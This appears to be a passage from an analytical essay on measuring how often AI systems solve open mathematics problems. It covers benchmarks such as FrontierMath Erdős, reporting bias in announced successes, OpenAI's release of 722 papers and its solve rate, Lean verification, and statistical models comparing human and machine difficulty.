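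Taken literally, equal effort would mean spending $2,000 on mathematicians, which would pay for two hours of work on each of the ten problems and almost certainly produce nothing. The comparison is more interesting if it counts everything AI companies have spent on mathematics. Silver suggested that this might be a fairly high share of all recent spending on mathematical proofs, because there are few working mathematicians and most also have to teach.

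Zvi guesses that more money for mathematicians would not achieve much in the short term. The good ones are few and already motivated, training more takes many years, and those who switched areas would probably need years to get results. He thinks money could help by directing mathematicians to problems that someone suspects are solvable. If he is right, a constant price of $100 an hour is realistic for a small experiment but not for a large programme, which would soon run out of well-suited experts.

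Prizes have had limited success as an incentive. Erdős offered money for many of his problems, with larger amounts for those he thought harder or more important. Bloom's list includes many problems with large prizes, and they were all still open in August 2026. Without the prizes, though, people might have solved even fewer.

Equal budgets also don't make the two sides' starting points independent. One of the ten results was about quantum games played several times in parallel. Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on this problem as a graduate student and proved a weaker version in 2016. In comments quoted by Zvi, he said the AI proof starts where his paper left off. The $2,000 doesn't include his years of work, but a human building on his paper wouldn't have had to pay for them either.

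### Whether machines fall behind on harder problems

A comparison on problems that take experts a week may not hold for problems that take them five years. At a workshop in September 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that as proofs get longer, the time a machine needs to find them grows much faster than the time a trained mathematician needs. If so, machines could be far ahead on problems with short proofs and far behind on problems with long ones.

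Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested a version of this idea. Project Euler is a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Holmes and Schmitt took 50 recent puzzles and 3,840 AI attempts at them. They measured human difficulty by the five fastest recorded solutions to each puzzle, and machine effort by the amount of text a model generated per correct answer. They then fitted the formula

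*t*(machine) = *a* × *t*(human)^*b*

*b* was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems with usable data, whereas Gowers's hypothesis predicts that it is greater than 1. For GPT-5.4, *b* was 0.644, which means that the model wrote only about 4.4 times as much text for a puzzle that took people ten times as long.

This is weaker evidence against Gowers than it looks, because the fit covers only puzzles that a model solved at least half the time. Holmes and Schmitt also point out that models write programs very quickly. Suppose a person spends 30 minutes on the mathematics and two hours on programming, while a model spends 45 minutes on the mathematics and 15 on programming. The model finishes first although it is slower at the mathematics. An Erdős conjecture involves much less programming, so the model's advantage could disappear.

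Success rates fell on harder puzzles, and for most models the decline was roughly exponential. GPT-5.4's chance of success halved with every additional four hours of human solving time. If that pattern continued, it would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of solving a puzzle that took the fastest people 72 hours.

Astra's results suggest that we can't extend this curve to open problems. Experts' medians for such problems are weeks to years, so the curve would predict a success rate of practically zero even for a much better model. One likely reason for the mismatch is that people spend most of their time on an open problem trying approaches that fail, so a successful argument can still be short. Astra could also check its work in Lean and try again within the same attempt, so a single mistake didn't have to ruin the attempt. Most of the models on Project Euler gave one final answer without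 being told whether it was right.

The choice of human comparison group also made a large difference. Holmes and Schmitt estimated how long a puzzle can take people before GPT-5.4's chance of solving it drops to 50%. Their estimate was 2.7 hours using only the fastest human solver, 4.3 hours using the fastest five, and 107 hours using the fastest 50, although the model's answers were the same each time. Part of the increase arises because the website measures time from a puzzle's publication, so someone who started two days late appears to have taken two days longer. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI.

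A human comparison could add a lot to the results from OpenProblemBench, the set of 82 problems in mathematics and physics. Each model had up to 12 hours per problem, and Astra solved 14% on average across the four AI judges. Li and colleagues tested no people, and they list baselines from human researchers among the things future versions should add.

To solve 14% of the problems in 12 hours each, experts would need a median solving time of about 55 hours. That may be realistic for some problems, since many of the physics questions ask the solver to extend a known construction. But the mathematics questions include Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. According to one of the judges, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems and one of the 46 mathematics problems. To match those scores, experts would need a median of 33 hours in physics and about two months in mathematics,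 so a single human rate for the whole list would hide a large difference between the subjects. Paying experts for 12 hours on every problem would cost about $98,000.

### An experiment with a human control group

A direct test would assign open problems at random to paid experts working without AI, to machines working alone, or to experts working with AI. Bloom's list is a poor choice for this because giving each problem one expert for 72 hours would cost about $490,000 and would probably produce between zero and two solutions. Problems that experts expect to take three months or less would be much more informative.

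Suppose each expert works for 80 hours, spread over several weeks to allow time for thinking. If the median solving time is three months, about 10% would succeed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% and a 20% solve rate, each group needs about 200 problems. At $8,000 per expert, each of the two groups that include people would cost $1.6 million. Running Astra for 80 hours on each of 200 problems would cost only about $260,000, so the organisers could also run it with $8,000 per problem and compare it with the experts at both equal hours and equal money.

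The organisers should choose an expert for every problem before they draw which problems go to experts and which to machines. Otherwise experts might volunteer for problems that look easy and leave the rest to the machines. The organisers could also save money by letting the machine attempt every problem in secret, since its attempts use up nothing that the experts need. Both sides would then face the same problems, and fewer would be enough.

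Much of the procedure could follow First Proof. Abouzaid and colleagues asked contributors to record in advance how difficult their problems were, for example by noting how long they had taken to solve. They also kept the problems away from AI systems that might store them, and replaced the names of the AI systems with those of animals before sending the solutions to referees. In an experiment with human participants, all the proofs would also need to be in a similar style, or the referees might recognise which ones came from a machine. Recording experts' estimates beforehand would also show whether those estimates really are no better than noise.

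The group using AI matters because many mathematicians now use it in their work. Quanta Magazine reports that some have used AI to do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months. If a day with AI accomplished as much as a month without it on any open problem, 72 hours of work, or nine working days, would equal nine months. Experts whose median solving time without AI is one year would then solve about 28 of Bloom's 68 conjectures in those 72 hours. The real gain is probably much smaller, because people remember and report the cases where AI helped most.

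Random assignment would also avoid arguments about who deserves the credit. In August 2026 a team solved a well-known problem on Epoch AI's list by finding a polynomial with a particular symmetry. Epoch AI quoted one member as saying it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. A randomised experiment would not require anyone to separate them, because the benefit of AI to experts would be the difference between the solve rates of experts with and without it.

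Finally, the organisers should record when each solution arrives as well as the total number. A machine might be ahead after 20 hours and then find nothing more, while the experts need 40 hours to get started and overtake it by hour 80. If the problems covered a range of difficulty, from a week of expert time to three months, the same records would also test Gowers's hypothesis on real research problems.

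## Unreported failures and different meanings of "solved"

A controlled experiment would record every attempt, including the failures. But most of the evidence about AI and open problems comes from announcements of solutions, which are not enough to calculate a solve rate. Ten solutions would give a solve rate of 50% if the model tried 20 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, based on a public lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) warns that much of the public evidence has a severe reporting bias, because people announce successes and not failures. Announcements also often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how close earlier papers had already come to the answer.

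### Ten solutions from an unknown number of attempts

OpenAI published ten results in August 2026 without giving a solve rate. According to Zvi, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that "yes we did try other major problems without success", and added that the model had solved no Millennium Prize Problems and that OpenAI hadn't spent a lot on each problem. By his account, the solve rate was below 100%, but it could have been 80% or 1%.

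Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. Those failures affect both the solve rate and the cost per solution. OpenAI's estimate of about $2,000 for all ten solutions, which Willison took to mean up to $2,000 each, covers only the successes. If one attempt in ten succeeded, and failures cost as much as successes, the real cost per solution would be ten times as high.

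Within a day or so, Levent Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Five out of ten is not Fable's solve rate on open problems, though some commentators concluded from this result that Astra was not a big advance. Another model had just shown that all ten problems were solvable. On Bloom's list, where nobody knew which problems were within reach, Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68.

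Such a test also can't show that Fable is better than Astra, because Astra scores 100% on a list of its own successes. Zvi suggests that OpenAI should have had a control group, for example by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same problems and a similar budget. A fair comparison would have to include the problems Astra failed to solve.

### Published papers leave out most failures

Research papers have a similar bias. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution. Those papers mentioned 717 named open problems, and an AI model classified each one from the authors' own descriptions:

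| Status in the paper | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully resolved | 510 | 71% |
| Partially resolved | 93 | 13% |
| Still open | 103 | 14% |
| Unclear | 11 | 2% |

This does not mean that mathematicians using AI solve 71% of the problems they try. Suppose they try 1,000 problems and solve 5% of them. If they write a paper about every success but only 2% of the failures, there will be 50 papers about solutions and 19 about failures, so 72% of the papers will report a solution.

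In early 2026 Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, including the failures. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the attempts succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on the easier problems. At about the same time, GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Someone who followed only the news would have seen that solution and none of the failures in the database. The 1% to 2% figure is now long out of date, as is Tao's similar estimate from that time.

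### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

For its next large release, OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had given the model. The company announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October it published 722 papers by the model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

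Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a solve rate of 9.3%. However, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described only 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The table shows how the solve rate changes with the definition of "solved".

| What counts as solved | Number of results | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
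| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |
| A full solution with a complete Lean proof | 18 to 156 | 0.5% to 3.9% |

The last row is a range because some of the Lean proofs may cover only special cases. The 234 full solutions and the 156 results with Lean proofs add up to 390, which is 18 more than the total, so at least 18 full solutions have Lean proofs.

Chance affects the 9.3% much less than it affected the score of 2 out of 68. If the 4,000 problems were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8.4% to 10.2%. The choice of definition for "solved" affects the rate more than chance does.

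The 9.3% is still not the solve rate for a fixed budget. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But Leech and colleagues note that at least one result, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more computing. A solve rate for the standard procedure should count any problem solved only with extra resources as a failure.

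OpenAI said that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true figure may be higher, because a model that doesn't find a proof may keep working until its budget runs out.

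Leech and colleagues also contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but they don't explain which problems that rate covered. The same model could solve 45% of a short list of promising problems and 9% of a much longer list, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the model got worse.

### When a partial result counts as a solution

Whether a result counts as a full solution can depend on how the problem is worded. The October release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2. The proof doesn't settle the hypothesis, but it would fully solve a problem that asked only for a strip of fixed width with no zeros, which nobody had managed to prove before. TechSpot quotes Alex Kontorovich,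 a mathematician at Rutgers University, as saying that a human who did this would receive "an instant Fields Medal".

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, are a more contentious example. OpenAI announced in September that its model had resolved the Millennium Prize Problem about them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) objects that the proof covers only the equations with an added outside force, a version that mathematicians expected to be much easier. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but critics disputed whether the Lean statement matched the original. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the version without the force. A tally of AI successes could count the problem as solved in September or in November.

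### Corrections and later Lean proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the day after it released them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 papers. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

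These corrections barely change the solve rate. Even if each withdrawn paper was the main paper of a different group, the total falls only from 372 to 369, for a solve rate of 9.2%. But an error in one paper can invalidate several others. For example, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and this proof depends on two other new results in the release.

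A test by outside experts suggests that closer checking could substantially lower the number of problems counted as solved. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems in algebraic combinatorics on which GPT-6 Astra, with two hours per problem, produced no solution that passed both the checking program and an AI judge. OpenAI then tried its internal models and returned proposed solutions to 21 of the problems. The researchers who built the benchmark accepted 10 of them as genuine.

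At the same acceptance rate, experts would accept about 103 of the 216 October results without complete Lean proofs. Adding the 156 formally proved results gives 259, or 6.5% of 4,000. This estimate is probably too low, since the 21 were proposals sent to experts for checking, and OpenAI may have screened its public release more carefully.

Only one of the 21 proposed solutions appears in the October release. At least nine genuine solutions are therefore missing from it, so OpenAI's published list doesn't include all its successes either.

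The share with Lean proofs will probably rise, because OpenAI has promised to add more as it obtains them. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the groups, found that most papers had no Lean proofs as of 11 October. If OpenAI formalised all 372 results, the Lean-based solve rate would rise from 3.9% to 9.3% without the model solving anything new. Anyone quoting that rate should give the date of the count.

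When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The zeta function result seems safe from a mismatch because its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's library.

### Mathematicians don't record their failures either

Mathematicians also rarely record how many problems they tried and failed to solve, and they may mention an attempt only after someone else succeeds. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu recalls trying many times with ChatGPT to settle a famous question about Thompson's group F, which OpenAI's model later answered. Zvi quotes Henry Yuen as saying that he set GPT-5.5 to work on his favourite problem a month before OpenAI solved it, but didn't make much progress. Neither the human nor the AI failure rate normally includes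 attempts like these.

It isn't clear what should count as a human attempt. OpenAI can count a problem as attempted once it has given the problem to the model, but a mathematician may think about a problem for an afternoon, return to it two years later and then use part of the work elsewhere. Tao mentions that mathematicians regularly receive emails with purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Counting each one as a failed attempt would make the human solve rate close to zero, while counting only published solutions as attempts would make it 100%.

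We therefore can't convert a human solve rate per year into one per attempt. In the earlier example, people solved 0.5% of both the neglected and the resistant problems each year, but they succeeded in 20% of their attempts on the neglected ones and 0.25% on the resistant ones. The model's rate of 5.9% would be less than a third of the human rate per attempt on the neglected problems and about 24 times the rate on the resistant ones.

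People also publish many partial results, such as Yuen's weaker theorem of 2016. A comparison that credits the model for its roughly 100 special cases would have to credit people for theirs, but nobody has counted how many special cases of the same 4,000 problems people have solved.

In his lecture, Tao argues that finding a proof is only the first of five stages in solving a problem. Others must then verify it, explain it clearly, accept it and build it into the standard theory of the field. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it.

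By that standard, many of the 372 results were not yet solutions when OpenAI released them. The AI solve rate would depend on how quickly mathematicians could read the papers, and Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. Such a rate would be a poor measure of a model's ability to find proofs, although it may be a better measure of what the proofs add to mathematics. Either way, it would be unfair to count AI solutions on the day of their release and human solutions only after years of review.

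### Which figure to compare with a human count

The 5.9% for full solutions is the best of the three figures to compare with a human count, because mathematicians don't count a special case as settling a conjecture and don't require a proof in Lean. The 3.9% is more comparable to Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, since both include only solutions proved in Lean, but the model, problems and budget all differ.

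Nobody knows the human solve rate per attempt, so even the 5.9% can't be compared with it. But it can be compared with how many problems people would have solved in the same period, the 39 days from the start of the model's training to the release. If people solve 0.6% to 1% of such problems a year, they would have solved three or four of the 4,000 in that time. At 10% a year, they would have solved about 43.

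Even if experts eventually rejected half of the model's 234 full solutions, the remaining 117 would be more than twice the highest human estimate. This is strong evidence that the model was solving these problems faster than mathematicians were. But as with Astra's score, a lead in calendar time doesn't show who would solve more problems with equal effort.

The human estimates also come from other lists of problems. It would be hard to get a better estimate from OpenAI's own list, because OpenAI presumably left out any problems it knew people had already solved.

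When the number of attempts is unknown, another option is to count solved problems as a share of a list drawn up by outsiders. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is at least 18% of the list, however many of the 500 OpenAI's model attempted, provided that nobody adjusted the ranking after seeing the results. The 17 solved conjectures on Bloom's list are informative for the same reason, even though nobody knows how many attempts they took. Such a figure shows how much of a list AI can solve, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

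### What the advisory group asked OpenAI to disclose

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study set out what AI companies should publish with their results. Its nine members, who are unpaid, include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an external advisory board, but they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to create an independent group instead.

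The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) contains the resulting recommendations, several of which are directly relevant to solve rates. The table compares them with what OpenAI published.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model | Described only as an internal frontier model |
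| Publish the prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten results |
| Give the time taken and estimated cost | Estimates based on ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
| Report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Total number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results, with more promised |
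| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it explores alternatives |

AGMAI also asked companies to explain how they chose the problems. Two days after the release, the mathematician Henry Wilton complained in *Proofs and Prompts* that OpenAI had not shared fundamental information about its choice of problems or its failure rates. OpenAI had published the approximate number of attempts, which gives an overall failure rate of about 91%, but Wilton is right that one overall figure is not enough.

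The words "comparable difficulty" in the recommendation matter because an overall success rate can hide large differences between easier and harder problems. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 problems were fairly approachable and the model got a result on 300 of them, while the other 3,000 were much harder and it got a result on 72. The total would still be 372, or 9.3%, but the success rate would be 30% on the first set and 2.4% on the second. A mathematician would need the results broken down by field and difficulty to know what to expect on a new problem.

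### Objections to the release

Many objections to the October release were not about statistics. Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built over decades or centuries, and accused OpenAI of destroying the community's structures for financial gain. The Association for Human Mathematics, an independent group of professional mathematicians, said that nobody in the field had asked for this work and called the release of more than 700 documents at once a display of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Tao reposted its statement. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* raises the question of whether it is ethical to use AI to solve a large share of a field's open problems.

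Besides asking for more disclosure, AGMAI had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined, arguing that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models to develop tools that will speed up research. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly and would fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the results. On the withdrawn papers, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomed scrutiny and would correct errors promptly or withdraw a paper it couldn't repair.

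OpenAI's argument justifies testing models before releasing them, but not withholding the list of problems its model couldn't solve. That list might be more useful to mathematicians than another batch of solutions, and it would let other people check the solve rate. Once the model is public, they could give it a random sample of 200 of the original 4,000 problems, with the same budget and no internet access. If the true rate is about 9%, the sample would measure it to within roughly four percentage points.

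## What a low solve rate says about capability

GPT-6 Astra failed on 97% of FrontierMath Erdős. To conclude from this that the model is weak at research, one has to assume that the failed problems were beyond it, that a good researcher would have solved far more of them, and that solving set problems is a fair test of research.

The first assumption is wrong for at least three of the 66 failures, because Astra solved those conjectures when Epoch AI gave it more attempts and money. Other solvers had settled another 12 by 29 October, so nearly a quarter of the failures were on problems that somebody could solve in 2026. A failure on the benchmark means only that one attempt costing up to $300 did not produce a Lean proof.

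The second assumption has even less support. Erdős, who posed most of these problems, solved none of the 68, so by the same argument he would be a weaker researcher than Astra. If a typical problem on the list takes the best-suited expert a year, 68 such experts, each given 72 hours on one problem, would solve about as many as Astra did. A single mathematician would probably solve fewer, since nobody specialises in all these subjects.

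The third assumption would cause trouble even for a model that scored 100%, because mathematicians also choose questions, build theories and explain results.

This argument fails, but that doesn't show that Astra is a strong researcher. Astra's 66 failures are compatible with a wide range of abilities, and its two successes support some claims about it much better than others.

### Whether, how often and how widely

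It helps to separate three questions about an AI system: whether it can solve any problem of a given kind, how often it does, and how widely its ability extends.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| It can solve such a problem | One correct, new solution to the intended question | Five of Bloom's conjectures |
| It solves them at a certain rate | Every attempt on a fixed list, with one budget | 2 of 68 |
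| Its ability extends across a subject | Success rates for many kinds of problem | Of the five, three about graphs, two about whole numbers, none in geometry |

One good solution is enough to establish the first claim, however many other attempts fail. Adamczewski and Bloom make this kind of claim when they conclude that a current AI system can resolve open problems of genuine mathematical interest on its own.

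Estimating a solve rate requires counting failures as well as successes. FrontierMath Erdős includes both, but its 68 problems are too few to measure a rate of about 3% precisely. Epoch AI would need around 280 problems to measure it to within two percentage points.

The third claim has the least support. Fifteen of the 68 conjectures are about ordinary graphs, and Astra solved three of them, compared with two of the other 53. If the five it solved were a random draw from the list, there would be about a 7% chance that three or more were about ordinary graphs. This is only weak evidence that Astra is better at graph theory than at the other subjects.

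### Why a score near zero is a poor guide to the next score

Suppose every problem has a difficulty, and a system at level θ solves all the problems below that level and none above it. If the difficulties in a batch follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected score is

score = Φ(θ)

where Φ(θ) is the share of the bell curve that lies below θ. A score of 3% corresponds to a level of −1.88 and a score of 25% to −0.67, so a system needs to gain about 1.2 standard deviations to get from one to the other. That is about the distance between a person of average height and someone taller than 88% of people.

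The same improvement raises a score near zero much less than a score near 50%. On a list of 68 problems, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations adds about half a problem to a score of 3%, but 2.7 problems to a score of 50%. Steady progress can therefore look like almost nothing for a long time and then like a sudden jump.

Uncertainty about the starting level makes prediction even harder. The outer columns of this table are close to the ends of the confidence interval for Astra's success rate.

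| Gain in standard deviations | From 0.4% | From 3% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 8% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 7% | 25% | 47% |
| 2 | 26% | 55% | 76% |
| 3 | 64% | 87% | 96% |

Even if we knew exactly how much the next model would improve, say by 1.2 standard deviations, we could only predict a score between 7% and 47%. A score of zero is even less useful, because the system could be close to solving the easiest problem or far from it. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Bloom's list and 44% on a sample of the OEIS conjectures. The OEIS conjectures are easier, so they would be much better for tracking the next few models, although they would be less informative about resistant problems.

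The model leaves out luck. Astra solved problem 1 on two of four attempts, so its ability doesn't fully determine which problems it solves. If luck adds a random amount with standard deviation σ to a problem's difficulty on each attempt, the gain needed to move from 3% to 25% grows by a factor of √(1 + σ²). With σ at 0.5, the gain needed rises from 1.2 to about 1.35.

The bell curve is also a guess. If two of the 68 problems were easy and the other 66 were all far harder, several generations of better models could each score 3% before one of them solved dozens. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom expects uneven progress on the organization's Open Problems list, with batches of solutions followed by long periods of inactivity, and Daniel Litt predicts a burst of solutions and then a lull.

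The scores of 2 of 68 and 17 of 68, two months apart, were obtained under different conditions, so the gap of 1.2 standard deviations between them doesn't measure how much AI improved in that time. The 2 is the score of one model with one attempt per problem and a spending limit. The 17 is everything that anyone had solved, with any number of attempts and any budget. Astra's own total rose from two to five when Epoch AI spent more on it, although Astra itself had not changed. In this statistical model, that rise is equivalent to a gain of 0.44 standard deviations, over a third of the apparent improvement.

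Combining solvers also raises the count. If three systems each solve 10% of a list and their successes are unrelated, together they solve 27%. To measure progress on Bloom's list, Epoch AI would have to run a newer model under the original rules, leaving out any conjectures whose solutions the model could have seen in training.

### Two famous problems

In August 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, although Anthropic reported that the model found a new result on a related question along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

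Alpöge published the proof in Lean instead of as an ordinary paper. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), it has 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, volunteers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main math library, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

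Scientific American described the situation in August without making a forecast. The hypothesis was proved soon afterward, so anyone who took the failed attempt as a sign that it would stay unproved for years was wrong. The proof is far too long for a model to have written within the 72-hour limit of FrontierMath Erdős.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released its disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A task based on the conjecture had been on Epoch AI's Open Problems list, and every earlier model had scored zero on it. According to GeekRadar, the Lean proof establishes that one counterexample exists, while the papers claim there are infinitely many.

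The two results show that AI can help solve problems of the first rank, but they are very weak evidence of how often it can. The companies' models could have attempted five famous problems or five hundred and produced the same two solutions, which stand out only because the attempts succeeded. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs in a count for mathematicians working with AI rather than AI alone, because Alpöge steered Claude towards an approach before Claude took over much of the argument.

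Such results are also hard to fit into a model with only one scale of difficulty. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had considered OpenAI's early October result on the Riemann zeta function "complete science fiction". In such a model, a system that can get this result should be able to solve almost every easier problem, yet 51 of Bloom's 68 conjectures were still open more than three weeks later.

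Part of the explanation may be computing power, since OpenAI seems to have used far more of it on the zeta function than on a typical problem. Perhaps nobody made a comparable effort on the 51. But the problems that are hardest for people may also not be the hardest for machines.

### Whether people and machines find the same problems hard

Suppose each problem has one difficulty for people and another for machines, and both follow bell curves with correlation *r*. If *r* is 1, people and machines rank the problems in the same order. If it is 0, the two rankings are unrelated. Now take a system that solves half of all open problems, and test it on problems that are two standard deviations harder than average for people. Its expected score is

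Φ(−2*r* / √(1 − *r*²))

| Correlation | Expected score on problems that people find very hard |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002% |
| 0.7 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |

A score of about 3% on a list like Bloom's could come from a system that solves half of ordinary open problems, or from a weaker system that differs more from humans in which problems it finds hard.

In both cases, the machine will tend to solve problems that are unusually easy for it, and many of the solutions may look easy to people afterwards. The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, fits this pattern. It takes every possible ordering of the graph's points and counts the lines from the first point to later ones. The exact total depends on how many lines the graph has. A second argument shows that if some tree were missing from the graph, this total would have to be smaller than it is. Mathematicians had proved many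 special cases since 1962 without finding this short argument for the whole conjecture.

Available evidence suggests that difficulty for AI and difficulty for people are related but not identical. On Project Euler, GPT-5.4 succeeded less often on the puzzles that took people longer, but its effort grew more slowly than theirs as the puzzles got harder.

Reports from research mathematics are harder to interpret. Xiaolei Wu wrote in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's October release had settled almost all the major open problems in group theory, though not the Whitehead conjecture. A field's major problems usually vary widely in perceived difficulty, so the system looks more like one that can solve most of the field's problems than one that can solve only a few unusual ones. But without a list of the problems the model failed to solve, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same is true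 in other fields.

FrontierMath Erdős can't show how well human judgements of difficulty predict what AI can solve, because Adamczewski and Bloom did not publish a difficulty ranking of the 68 problems. If several experts now ranked the problems that remain open, their rankings could be compared with which ones AI later solves.

### Counterexamples and general proofs

Many people expected AI to mostly find counterexamples. A machine can search through huge numbers of objects for one that disproves a conjecture, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. In Epoch AI's collection of comments, the mathematician Dan Romik predicted that for at least a year, AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly involve counterexamples and rare objects. He also expected at least one dramatic new result within a year.

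He was right only about the dramatic result. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, are counterexamples. The proof about the zeta function is 199 pages long, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much longer.

Astra's record on Bloom's list suggests the same thing. Three of its five solutions are arguments about every case, and two show that something exists. The labels "proof" and "disproof" are misleading here. Two of the solutions are disproofs, but only the one for problem 1 works by constructing a surprising object. To disprove the conjecture in problem 74, Astra had to show that every graph of a certain kind needs at most three colours. It removed short loops of odd length from the graph in stages until two colours were enough, then put the deleted lines back, using a third colour where necessary. The proof of problem 571,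 however, has to show that certain graphs exist.

None of this shows that AI is better at general proofs than at counterexamples, because nobody has published how many problems of each type the models attempted. Suppose 400 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems called for a counterexample and 3,600 for a general proof. The model would then have succeeded on about 20% of the counterexample problems and 8% of the general-proof problems, so it would have a higher success rate on counterexamples even though most of its results were general proofs.

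### Old methods and new ideas

In his contribution to the Epoch AI collection, Bloom describes known mathematics as a spiky shape with many gaps between the spikes. He thinks AI has been very good at filling the gaps by connecting ideas from different specialities, and he asks whether it can also extend the outline by inventing new techniques. At the time of writing, he thought all of AI's progress had come from existing ideas, though often used in creative and unexpected ways.

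Several major results fit his description. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used deep results from class field theory, a part of number theory not usually applied to such problems. In one of the two disproofs of the Poincaré conjecture, the AI found a new use for lasagna modules, which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich.

Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two of the October solutions. The trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of systems that evolve over long periods. OpenAI's model applied it to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" even though they used his trick.

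Judgements of the zeta function result differ even more. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality as "nothing much", and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the paper also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes and similar numbers. The mathematician Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

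In human work too, it can be hard to tell a new idea from a new combination of old ones. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts may need time to tell which parts are new. Bloom suggests asking whether a method solves other problems or changes how mathematicians understand an area. The unit distance argument does well on the first test, since Quanta Magazine reports that people used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function result.

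Even if AI has so far only combined existing ideas, that is a weak reason to expect solve rates to stay low. Nobody knows how many open problems the right combination of known methods would solve, and the results since August suggest the number is large.

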